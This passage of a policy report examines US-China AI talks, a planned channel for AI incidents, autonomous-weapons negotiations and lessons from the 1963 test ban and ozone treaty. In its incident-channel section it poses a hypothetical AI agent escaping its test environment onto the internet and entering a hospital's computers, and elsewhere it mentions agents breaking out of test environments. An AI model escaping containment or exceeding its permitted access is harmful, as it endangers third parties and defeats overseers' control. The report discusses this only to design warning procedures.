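On 30 November, in the same week as the secret discovery, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards and published papers about it. Because the mathematics was public, independent cryptographers could judge the attack for themselves, and Caputo and colleagues report that they soon concluded it was not practical. Chinese cryptographers could read the same papers without asking either government, but they had only American and British assurances about the secret discovery, which affected current systems.

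China also lets foreigners examine some of its encryption work. In 2025 it launched an international competition to develop new encryption standards, and in September 2026 it published 119 proposals for researchers worldwide to attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that a team from universities in Finland and China collected 556 security findings in the first two months. The team credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. A model from Z.ai contributed to 56 of the 63.

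These results give American officials useful evidence about Chinese AI. They weaken the argument that only American models can find flaws in cryptography, and they support the companies' warning that others might repeat their discovery. But all 63 weaknesses were in experimental proposals, and some were in the software rather than the mathematics. Flaws in a new design are usually much easier to find than flaws in an algorithm that experts have attacked for decades, so the results don't show that Chinese models could already find the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret.

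Open-weight models allow the most thorough checks because a rival can repeat a published test without the developer's help, as American government testers did with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Using these models, public benchmarks and free testing software, rivals can build a shared body of evidence without signing an agreement.

This evidence is biased, though, because it covers what developers have chosen to release, which is often weaker or older than what they use internally. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A Chinese researcher who tested the public version carefully could still have underestimated what the model could do.

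Constantin also cites Axios, which described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, American officials are making important decisions using evidence that their own public can't see, let alone a rival. Washington can't easily inspect Chinese developers' unreleased models either.

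The most important private facts are what unreleased models can do, how they perform without safeguards, how many advanced chips each side has, and what has gone wrong inside companies and armed forces. Some of these would help an attacker or reveal a military weakness, so governments can reasonably keep them secret. But a developer wouldn't reveal how to build or steal anything by reporting how many safety tests it ran, how many its model failed, and how often its agents broke out of their test environments. A developer that hides those numbers is more likely to be avoiding embarrassment than protecting national security.

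## Official talks on AI between rival governments

Governments can ask each other for facts that companies keep private, such as how often AI agents break out of their test environments. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. In September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have not published a joint finding about how any AI system behaves.

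After most meetings, each government publishes its own account. Points that appear in both are the best public evidence of what both governments accept, since either could have left them out.

| Meeting | Reported by both governments | Reported by only one |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed the risks of AI | United States: concern about Chinese misuse of AI. China: objections to American restrictions on its AI industry |
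| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing that contradicts this |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | China: an agreement to start a government dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | United States: an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | United States: an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, announced in an interview |

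### From Geneva to Beijing

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. But China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also took part, so the Chinese side probably had more expertise than "mismatch" suggests.

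In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. Both governments put this in writing, but neither defined "human control". The agreement therefore rules out an AI system launching missiles by itself, but a president with only a few minutes to decide could still order a launch after seeing nothing but an AI system's summary of the warning data.

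The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. A Chinese spokesman announced the agreement first. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that the White House had not confirmed it, although Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI.

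The talks also moved to different officials. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues. The trade teams already meet often, which makes them a fairly stable channel. But the analysis predicts that this will tilt the AI talks towards trade questions. Trade negotiators also may not be well placed to judge technical questions, such as why an AI agent ignored its instructions.

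### One agreement with two names

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the first official talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. Leaving them out probably helped, since a dispute over chips could have taken up the whole meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" but described them as part of trade consultations.

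Xi visited Washington later that week, and each government then published its own list of results. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which can be set beside China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026):

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
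| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The White House and the Chinese ministry clearly accepted the same two arrangements. The evidence for the claim about the name is much weaker, because the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese state media were still using "artificial intelligence" in November. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

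The difference could matter if lawyers had to interpret the agreement. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people, so a literal reader might conclude that an accident with an ordinary AI agent did not require a warning. Trump applies the term to AI in general, so he probably didn't intend that restriction. A shared definition would remove the doubt, whichever name each country used.

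### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails, military AI, the new dialogue or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set guardrails, but that Trump said they had not gone into a specific definition of superintelligence.

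Bessent made the most concrete claim a day later, in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

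Bessent's first version of the agreement would forbid a warship's computer from firing an interceptor at an incoming missile without waiting for an officer. His second version would allow this, because shooting down one missile is not a major operation. Navies already use automatic defences of this kind, so the second version is much easier to believe. He also called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, which gave him a reason to present a loose exchange as a firm commitment.

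The public evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Xi may well have agreed in conversation, since the idea fits his public statements. But the Lima statement is better evidence of a shared position because both governments put it in writing.

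### Trump's objection and Xi's proposals

Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent defended the same position on security grounds, saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

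A good argument for this view is that nobody can yet verify most limits on AI. If the United States obeyed a global rule and a rival secretly ignored it, the rule would leave Americans less safe. But a technological lead doesn't protect a country from its own systems, as the OpenAI breach showed. It also offers little protection against models a rival has already released, unless defenders use their better models to repair software in time.

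Xi has consistently asked for cooperation. In 2025 he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At the White House in September 2026, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also wanted them to work together to prevent misuse of AI. The argument for joint prevention is that dangerous software crosses borders easily, so even the leading country's safety depends on how careful others are.

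Xi's proposals serve Chinese interests too. If the United States stopped "guarding" against China, Chinese companies could presumably buy better chips. A new global organisation would give more weight to the developing countries that Beijing has courted. Agreeing to "human control" commits China to very little until there is a clear way to test for it.

The two positions still allow bilateral arrangements. Sputnik reports that Trump, too, wanted the countries to keep talking because AI concerned humanity's future. His administration objects most to giving authority to an international body, which a direct warning between two governments does not do. Such a warning also gives Xi some of the cooperation he has asked for.

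### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes onto the internet and enters the computers of a Chinese hospital. The agent looks through some files, damages nothing and stops when the company shuts it down six hours later. The two governments have not published the details that determine whether Washington would tell Beijing.

The two governments first need to define a serious incident. A definition that requires actual harm might leave out this escape. The definition must also specify which government has to send the warning. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But if criminals in a third country ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, Beijing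 might know less about the attack than Washington did.

The governments need a reporting threshold, because officials will soon stop reading warnings if they receive too many. One country might have 1,000 AI incidents in a year, of which five threaten the other country. A rule that catches 90% of the dangerous incidents and wrongly includes 5% of the harmless ones would produce about 54 warnings, and only about one in 12 would involve a real threat. A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but might miss a dangerous incident, such as one affecting a hospital.

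A warning also needs evidence that the receiver can check. Without revealing how the model works, the Americans could send the time of the intrusion and the internet addresses the agent used, and the hospital could look for both in its records. Without such evidence, a government could disguise a deliberate cyberattack as an accident by blaming a runaway agent. Matching records would confirm that the intrusion happened but not that it was unintentional, so Chinese investigators might also ask for the agent's activity log. American officials would be reluctant to hand over a log that described weaknesses in the company's security.

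If a 24-hour deadline runs from when the company discovers the escape, and the company takes ten days to notice, Beijing might not hear until the eleventh day. Domestic rules can add to the delay, because a government can't pass on what a company hasn't told it. California's 2025 law on frontier models gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A short first message, with corrections to follow, would be more useful than a complete report two weeks later. The nuclear test monitoring centre in Vienna also sends out early results and corrects them later.

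Somebody must also have the authority to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, a problem that a working telephone line would not have solved. For AI, the person on duty would need quick access to technical staff and to leaders who could order a company or an army to stop something. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

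Governments are unlikely to report their own accidents to rivals if every warning is treated as an admission of fault. They could agree that sending a warning does not mean accepting legal responsibility, and that the government receiving it will ask questions before retaliating. These promises would be hard to keep if patients had died, but they might make countries more willing to report near misses.

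### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on rules for reporting nuclear accidents until eight years later. On 30 September 1971, they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Its text covers much of what the AI announcements leave out:

| Requirement | 1971 agreement | AI channel, from public statements in 2026 |
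|---|---|---|
| Events covered | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on missile warning systems; interference with those systems | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
| Threshold | The event could create a risk of nuclear war | The incident is "serious" |
| Deadline | Immediately | Promptly |
| Evidence | None specified | None specified |
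| Route | Mainly the hotline | Not announced |
| Duty to act | Try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | None announced |

The countries also promised to announce some missile launches in advance and to consult each other about how the agreement was working. Both knew that the other might mistake an accident for an attack. That was reason enough to exchange warnings, so they did not need a shared assessment of how likely an accident was.

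The 1971 threshold still left a lot to each government's judgement. In November 1979, a training tape made American computers display a false warning of a Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to President Carter about it. A government that quickly recognises its own false alarm may see no risk of war and so no duty to report it, even though its rival would want to know at once.

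AI is harder to cover with such an agreement than nuclear weapons were. In 1971 the two governments owned their nuclear weapons and knew roughly where each one was. Companies run most frontier AI models, and anyone can copy an open-weight one. AI incidents can also be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. A hospital may take weeks to realise that an AI agent has been in its network. The AI agreement therefore needs more detail than the nuclear one did, but so far it has much less.

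### What was operating by December 2026

Officials had discussed AI at least once, in September. On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The outlet's *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still in development and that the governments planned to share good testing practices. Sharing them could help address the differences in method that make American and Chinese test results hard to compare.

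A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By 5 December, neither had announced that the channel was working. They may have made more progress in private. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The missing definition matters in cases like the secret cryptographic weaknesses that American companies found in 2026. The discovery could affect Chinese systems, but it was not an accident, and no AI system had escaped or attacked anyone. The United States could therefore tell Britain but not China without clearly breaking the September agreement. Beijing may have expected the channel to cover dangerous new abilities as well as accidents, but the two governments still have to settle whether it does.

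### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Many more governments take part in the talks on autonomous weapons, which are roughly weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a result. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, but they could not agree on how to define the weapons.

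Take a drone that circles over a battlefield, searches for enemy radar and destroys it by crashing into it. Its operator can call it back, and its software doesn't change during the flight. The three largest military powers have proposed or adopted definitions that treat it differently:

| Country | Main elements of its definition | Does the drone qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in Pentagon policy | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention | Yes |
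| Russia, in a proposal to the Geneva talks | An unmanned device, other than a munition, that performs its mission without any involvement by an operator | Probably not, because the drone is itself a munition |
| China, in its 2018 position paper | It is lethal, works without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations | No, because the operator can recall it |

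In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that could not be stopped, which hardly any army would want, so the position was easy to take. China later distinguished between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which would let countries keep many of the systems they are building.

The American definition is much broader, but the United States has not wanted a treaty that bans everything the definition covers. American officials have argued that the laws of war already apply, and they prefer non-binding guidelines. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has opposed new binding rules more openly. When the UN General Assembly called for further work on the subject in December 2023, the United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained.

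On 21 November 2026, governments at the Geneva conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Their experts have two years to draft a text, whereas the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Governments left open whether the rules would be binding, which allowed both countries that want a treaty and countries that oppose one to accept the decision.

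The decision came two days after the Shenzhen meeting. If Trump and Xi did agree that humans must be involved in major military operations, their diplomats still have to decide what "involved" means for a particular weapon. The word covers an officer who approves each target as well as one who activates a swarm of drones and then leaves it unsupervised.

No standing scientific panel covers military AI. Diplomats, lawyers and military officers do most of the negotiating in the Group of Governmental Experts that has met in Geneva since 2017, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is limited to studying non-military uses. Scientists could still help without seeing secret weapons. For example, they could test how often commercial recognition software mistakes a bus for a military truck in smoke, or how often people reject a wrong recommendation when they have five seconds to decide. Seismologists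 did comparable work in Geneva for two decades without having to say whether governments should ban nuclear tests.

Such measurements of error rates might help governments agree on narrow rules, such as how much time an operator must have to cancel an attack. They would probably not end the dispute over definitions, because China knows that its definition excludes most real weapons and the United States knows that its definition includes some it wants to keep.

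### Are the talks worth having?

Supporters of the American-Chinese talks think that officials need practice before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular work between officials could make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). That relationship is a weak foundation, especially since Trump has to leave office in January 2029.

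Governments can also learn things from regular talks that they can't learn from a summit. Officials who exchange testing methods may discover that they have been using the same word for different things. Each side can also learn what the other fears from the questions it keeps asking, even if they go unanswered. For example, Chinese officials might keep asking about escaped agents, and American officials about open-weight models.

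Intelligence agencies can use the same exchange to gather information. A detailed question about one kind of attack may reveal that the questioner's country has suffered it, and a description of a safety test may reveal what a country's models can do. The risk is greater when one delegation brings engineers and the other brings mostly people who are there to listen. Written questions that both sides must answer would reduce the risk, though neither side could be sure that the other had answered fully.

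Governments can also use talks to avoid decisions. In the 1980s some American officials welcomed long discussions about measuring nuclear tests because they delayed a complete ban. A government could similarly use an AI dialogue to tell critics that it was already dealing with the problem. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten controls on China anyway. The United States did announce tighter chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. That supports their prediction but doesn't prove that the talks were insincere, since a government can compete over chips and still want to hear about accidents.

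The history so far partly supports both sides. Two and a half years after Geneva, the public results are short and contain no technical findings. But the governments have moved from a single meeting to an agreed dialogue and a planned channel while accusing each other of serious wrongdoing.

A drill would be an easy way to find out how serious Washington and Beijing are about the talks. American and Soviet operators regularly sent test messages over the hotline, so they knew it worked and somebody was listening. Washington and Beijing could send each other a report of an invented incident once a month and measure how long it took to reach someone with the authority to respond. They would not have to share any secrets, and a government using the talks only for delay would struggle to explain why nobody had answered.

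## Whether agreed facts lead to agreements

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without first agreeing on how any AI system behaves. Governments also signed important treaties in 1963 and 1987 while experts still disagreed about relevant facts. Supporters of shared assessments usually expect the opposite order, in which governments find it easier to cooperate after scientists settle the facts. On climate change, governments have accepted most of the facts for decades and still do less than their own goals require.

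### The 1963 test ban

By the early 1960s, the American-Soviet dispute over underground nuclear tests had become one over the number of inspections. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the Soviet Union would allow no more than three a year on its territory. The United States and Britain first argued that the number should depend on how well instruments could detect explosions, but eventually said they could accept seven. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search and which events would justify a visit.

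On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side thought it could detect violations with its own instruments. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) stressed that it prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". An underground test would break the treaty only if it spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, where other countries could measure the debris themselves.

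This case shows that rivals can sign an agreement without settling every technical question. Shared facts may still have been necessary, because the two sides banned only what they agreed they could detect. But agreement on detection wasn't enough by itself. The Soviet Union had rejected a similar proposal in 1962, when detection was probably about as good, so it probably changed its mind for political reasons.

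Leaving underground tests out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty limited what it achieved. Kennedy assured the Senate that American laboratories would keep testing underground. The Nuclear Museum credits the treaty with reducing fallout, but quotes the historian Richard Rhodes's judgement that it "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race".

### The ozone treaty

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from radiation that can cause skin cancer.

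When governments met in Montreal in September 1987 to negotiate limits on CFCs, their scientific advisers had more confidence in the theory that CFCs deplete ozone than in the measurements. According to Albritton's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the advisers told them that if emissions grew by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. If countries froze emissions, the advisers said, the average loss would be no more than about 2%, but it could reach 7% at the latitude of Oslo or St Petersburg.

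The advisers could not agree on whether the ozone layer was already thinning. Satellite readings suggested a drop of about 13% at high latitudes and altitudes since 1978, more than the theory predicted. Sceptics replied that the satellite's sensors drifted and that six or seven years was too short to establish a trend. The advisers also left the Antarctic ozone hole out of the case for a treaty, because scientists had not agreed on its cause. The negotiators therefore had an accepted explanation but no agreed measurements.

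The evidence about the hole arrived just too late for the negotiations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | British scientists report that springtime ozone over Antarctica has fallen by about 40% since the 1960s |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol; on the same day, a research aircraft flies into the hole and finds little ozone where chlorine monoxide is plentiful |
| About two weeks later | Scientists announce the first results of the Antarctic expedition |
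| March 1988 | An international panel blames CFCs and related chemicals for the hole and finds that ozone has also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere |
| 1990 | Governments strengthen the protocol in London |

Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine destroys ozone. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, counts the flight of 16 September among the most compelling evidence that human-made chemicals were involved. But The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that even after the first results, NASA scientists said it was too early to speculate about what the hole meant for the rest of the world.

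The 1988 assessment made governments willing to accept stricter limits. The original protocol required countries to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by 1999. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005) explains that the new findings showed the models behind these limits had probably underestimated the damage. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), then recommended ending production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, according to UNEP's *Final Report*. Over the years, governments expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

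The parties to the Montreal Protocol could revise it fairly easily because it required regular scientific reviews and a meeting in 1990 to consider changes. The experts who designed the nuclear test detection network in 1958 had no such procedure, so new data threatened their whole agreement.

Some accounts give the ozone hole a larger role. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, international efforts to regulate CFCs made little progress until the hole was discovered. This is plausible, since an alarming discovery can worry politicians before anyone has explained it. In a recollection on NOAA's website, a scientist claims that the expedition's results had an "immediate impact" on the Montreal meeting. The dates make this doubtful, although news of earlier flights may have reached some delegates.

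Benedick, the chief American negotiator, calls a common body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". About 150 scientists of various nationalities had prepared a major assessment before the talks, and Albritton also considers that assessment the real scientific foundation of the treaty. But business interests mattered too. An American coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, before formal negotiations began. The European Community resisted for longer, and Benedick recalls finding one of its official instructions on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer. The same science was available on both sides of the Atlantic, so it can't explain why the Community resisted for longer.

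### Games with a hidden threshold

All countries accept the goal of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, and in 2009 the Copenhagen Accord defined this as keeping warming below 2°C. But the emission cuts countries pledged virtually guaranteed they would miss the target. One explanation is that cutting emissions is expensive. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tests another explanation, that nobody knows exactly where catastrophe begins.

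Four hundred students in Magdeburg, Germany, took part in the experiment in 40 groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for efforts to prevent a catastrophe, and another €20 that they could not spend. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

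The researchers varied what the players knew. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. In some groups the loss was also uncertain, at anything from €10 to €20:

| What players did not know | Average contribution by the group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
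| The size of the loss | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| The threshold and the size of the loss | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain why the threshold mattered more than the size of the loss. If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and contributes 15 chips, each player ends up with €32.50. A player who instead contributes nothing saves €6 but pushes the group below the threshold and ends up with only €22.75. Even if the loss turned out to be only €10, that player would still end up with less than by contributing.

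If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and everyone contributes 20 chips to be safe, each player ends up with €30. A player who withholds the ten expensive chips saves €10 but loses €0.50 in earnings from them. It also raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so the player is still €8 better off. But if everyone does the same, the group contributes only 100 chips, catastrophe is virtually certain and each player is left with €20.

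In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett describes nature itself as enforcing the agreement when the threshold for catastrophe is known. When the threshold is uncertain, each player can hope that a little cheating won't matter.

How precisely must the threshold be known? If its possible values cover a range of R chips, holding back one expensive chip raises the risk by 1/R. The player saves €1, forgoes €0.05 in earnings and loses an average of €15/R. Contributing therefore pays only if 15/R is at least 0.95, which means that R can be no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges on either side of the limit:

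| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a replication.

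*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a more realistic experiment, in which groups of six contributed money over ten rounds. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven of ten groups reached the midpoint of $120, compared with three of ten groups that received no warning. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance, but the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received it contributed the $132 needed to be certain of reaching the threshold.

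### From students to states

These experiments show that people respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts, but not that governments face the same incentives. The researchers set the costs and told players the exact odds, whereas governments argue about both. The students who played in Magdeburg were also equally rich and made one real decision, while countries differ widely in wealth and negotiate for decades. States may do better than the students because they can punish cheating, or worse because leaders may leave office before the damage occurs.

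Climate pledges fall short of targets, which resembles the results of the games with an uncertain threshold. But high costs and domestic politics could also cause this shortfall, so the resemblance only weakly supports the theory. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks scientists can never reduce uncertainty about climate thresholds to near zero. If he is right, better science alone won't solve the problem. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest making cooperation worthwhile in other ways, such as by restricting trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did.

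### Red lines for AI

AI improves so quickly that governments can rarely wait for clear evidence, a problem the United Nations panel calls the "evidence dilemma". The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if an assessment takes a year to prepare, the newest systems at publication could complete tasks about three to eight times as long as those the assessed systems could. Ozone scientists had more time because their ground stations had been recording since 1958 and the basic chemistry did not change with each new product.

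Some scientists want governments to agree in advance on red lines for AI, as Chinese and Western researchers proposed in Beijing in 2024. According to the United Nations panel, leading developers have already begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so these don't form a common limit.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to measure where the danger begins. The Singapore Consensus still treats this as a research problem. If Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments apply to AI, a vague red line would do little to restrain a government that expected to gain from going a bit further. This is only an analogy, since they suggest that their results could apply to space debris, antibiotic resistance and fishing but don't discuss AI.

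Governments can also choose a limit without knowing where the danger begins. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was a political compromise, but the United States and the Soviet Union could still measure explosions against it. For AI, governments could prohibit the release of any model that completes a particular simulated cyberattack more than once in ten attempts. Testers could check this under an agreed protocol, even if the danger began at a lower or higher success rate.

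Such a limit would not enforce itself, because a country that broke it might suffer no harm. The 2°C target has the same weakness. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists have never established it as the point where danger begins, and negotiators were already discussing 1.5°C a year after Copenhagen. A precise limit could also give false comfort, because AI developers might build right up to it and it might turn out to be too high. In the Magdeburg games, groups that knew the threshold contributed almost exactly enough to reach it.

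### What shared facts can still do

Even when shared facts don't produce an agreement, they may make a later one quicker to negotiate. According to the State Department, years of discussion had greatly reduced the areas of disagreement before the ten-day negotiation in Moscow. Those discussions probably helped, but so did leaving underground tests out of the agreement.

The ozone case is better evidence that agreed facts can lead to agreements. Governments took 13 years after Molina and Rowland's hypothesis to agree on a treaty, but only about three more to strengthen it substantially. By then they had a treaty and trusted assessments, so new findings could lead directly to new limits. Growing alarm and the prospect of substitutes for CFCs also helped.

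Shared facts can also make governments less likely to plan for the worst. Once seismologists understood the geology of the Soviet test site, the highest estimates of Soviet yields became hard to defend. But American officials kept accusing the Soviet Union for years, so the facts helped only once officials were willing to use them.

The threshold experiments suggest that partial progress has some value. When the researchers narrowed the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20, every group still failed, but the share of players who kept their pledges rose from 18% to 55%. Governments might similarly become more reliable partners well before they solve the problem. This effect may be limited, though, because decades of increasingly firm climate findings have not brought countries' pledges into line with their goals.
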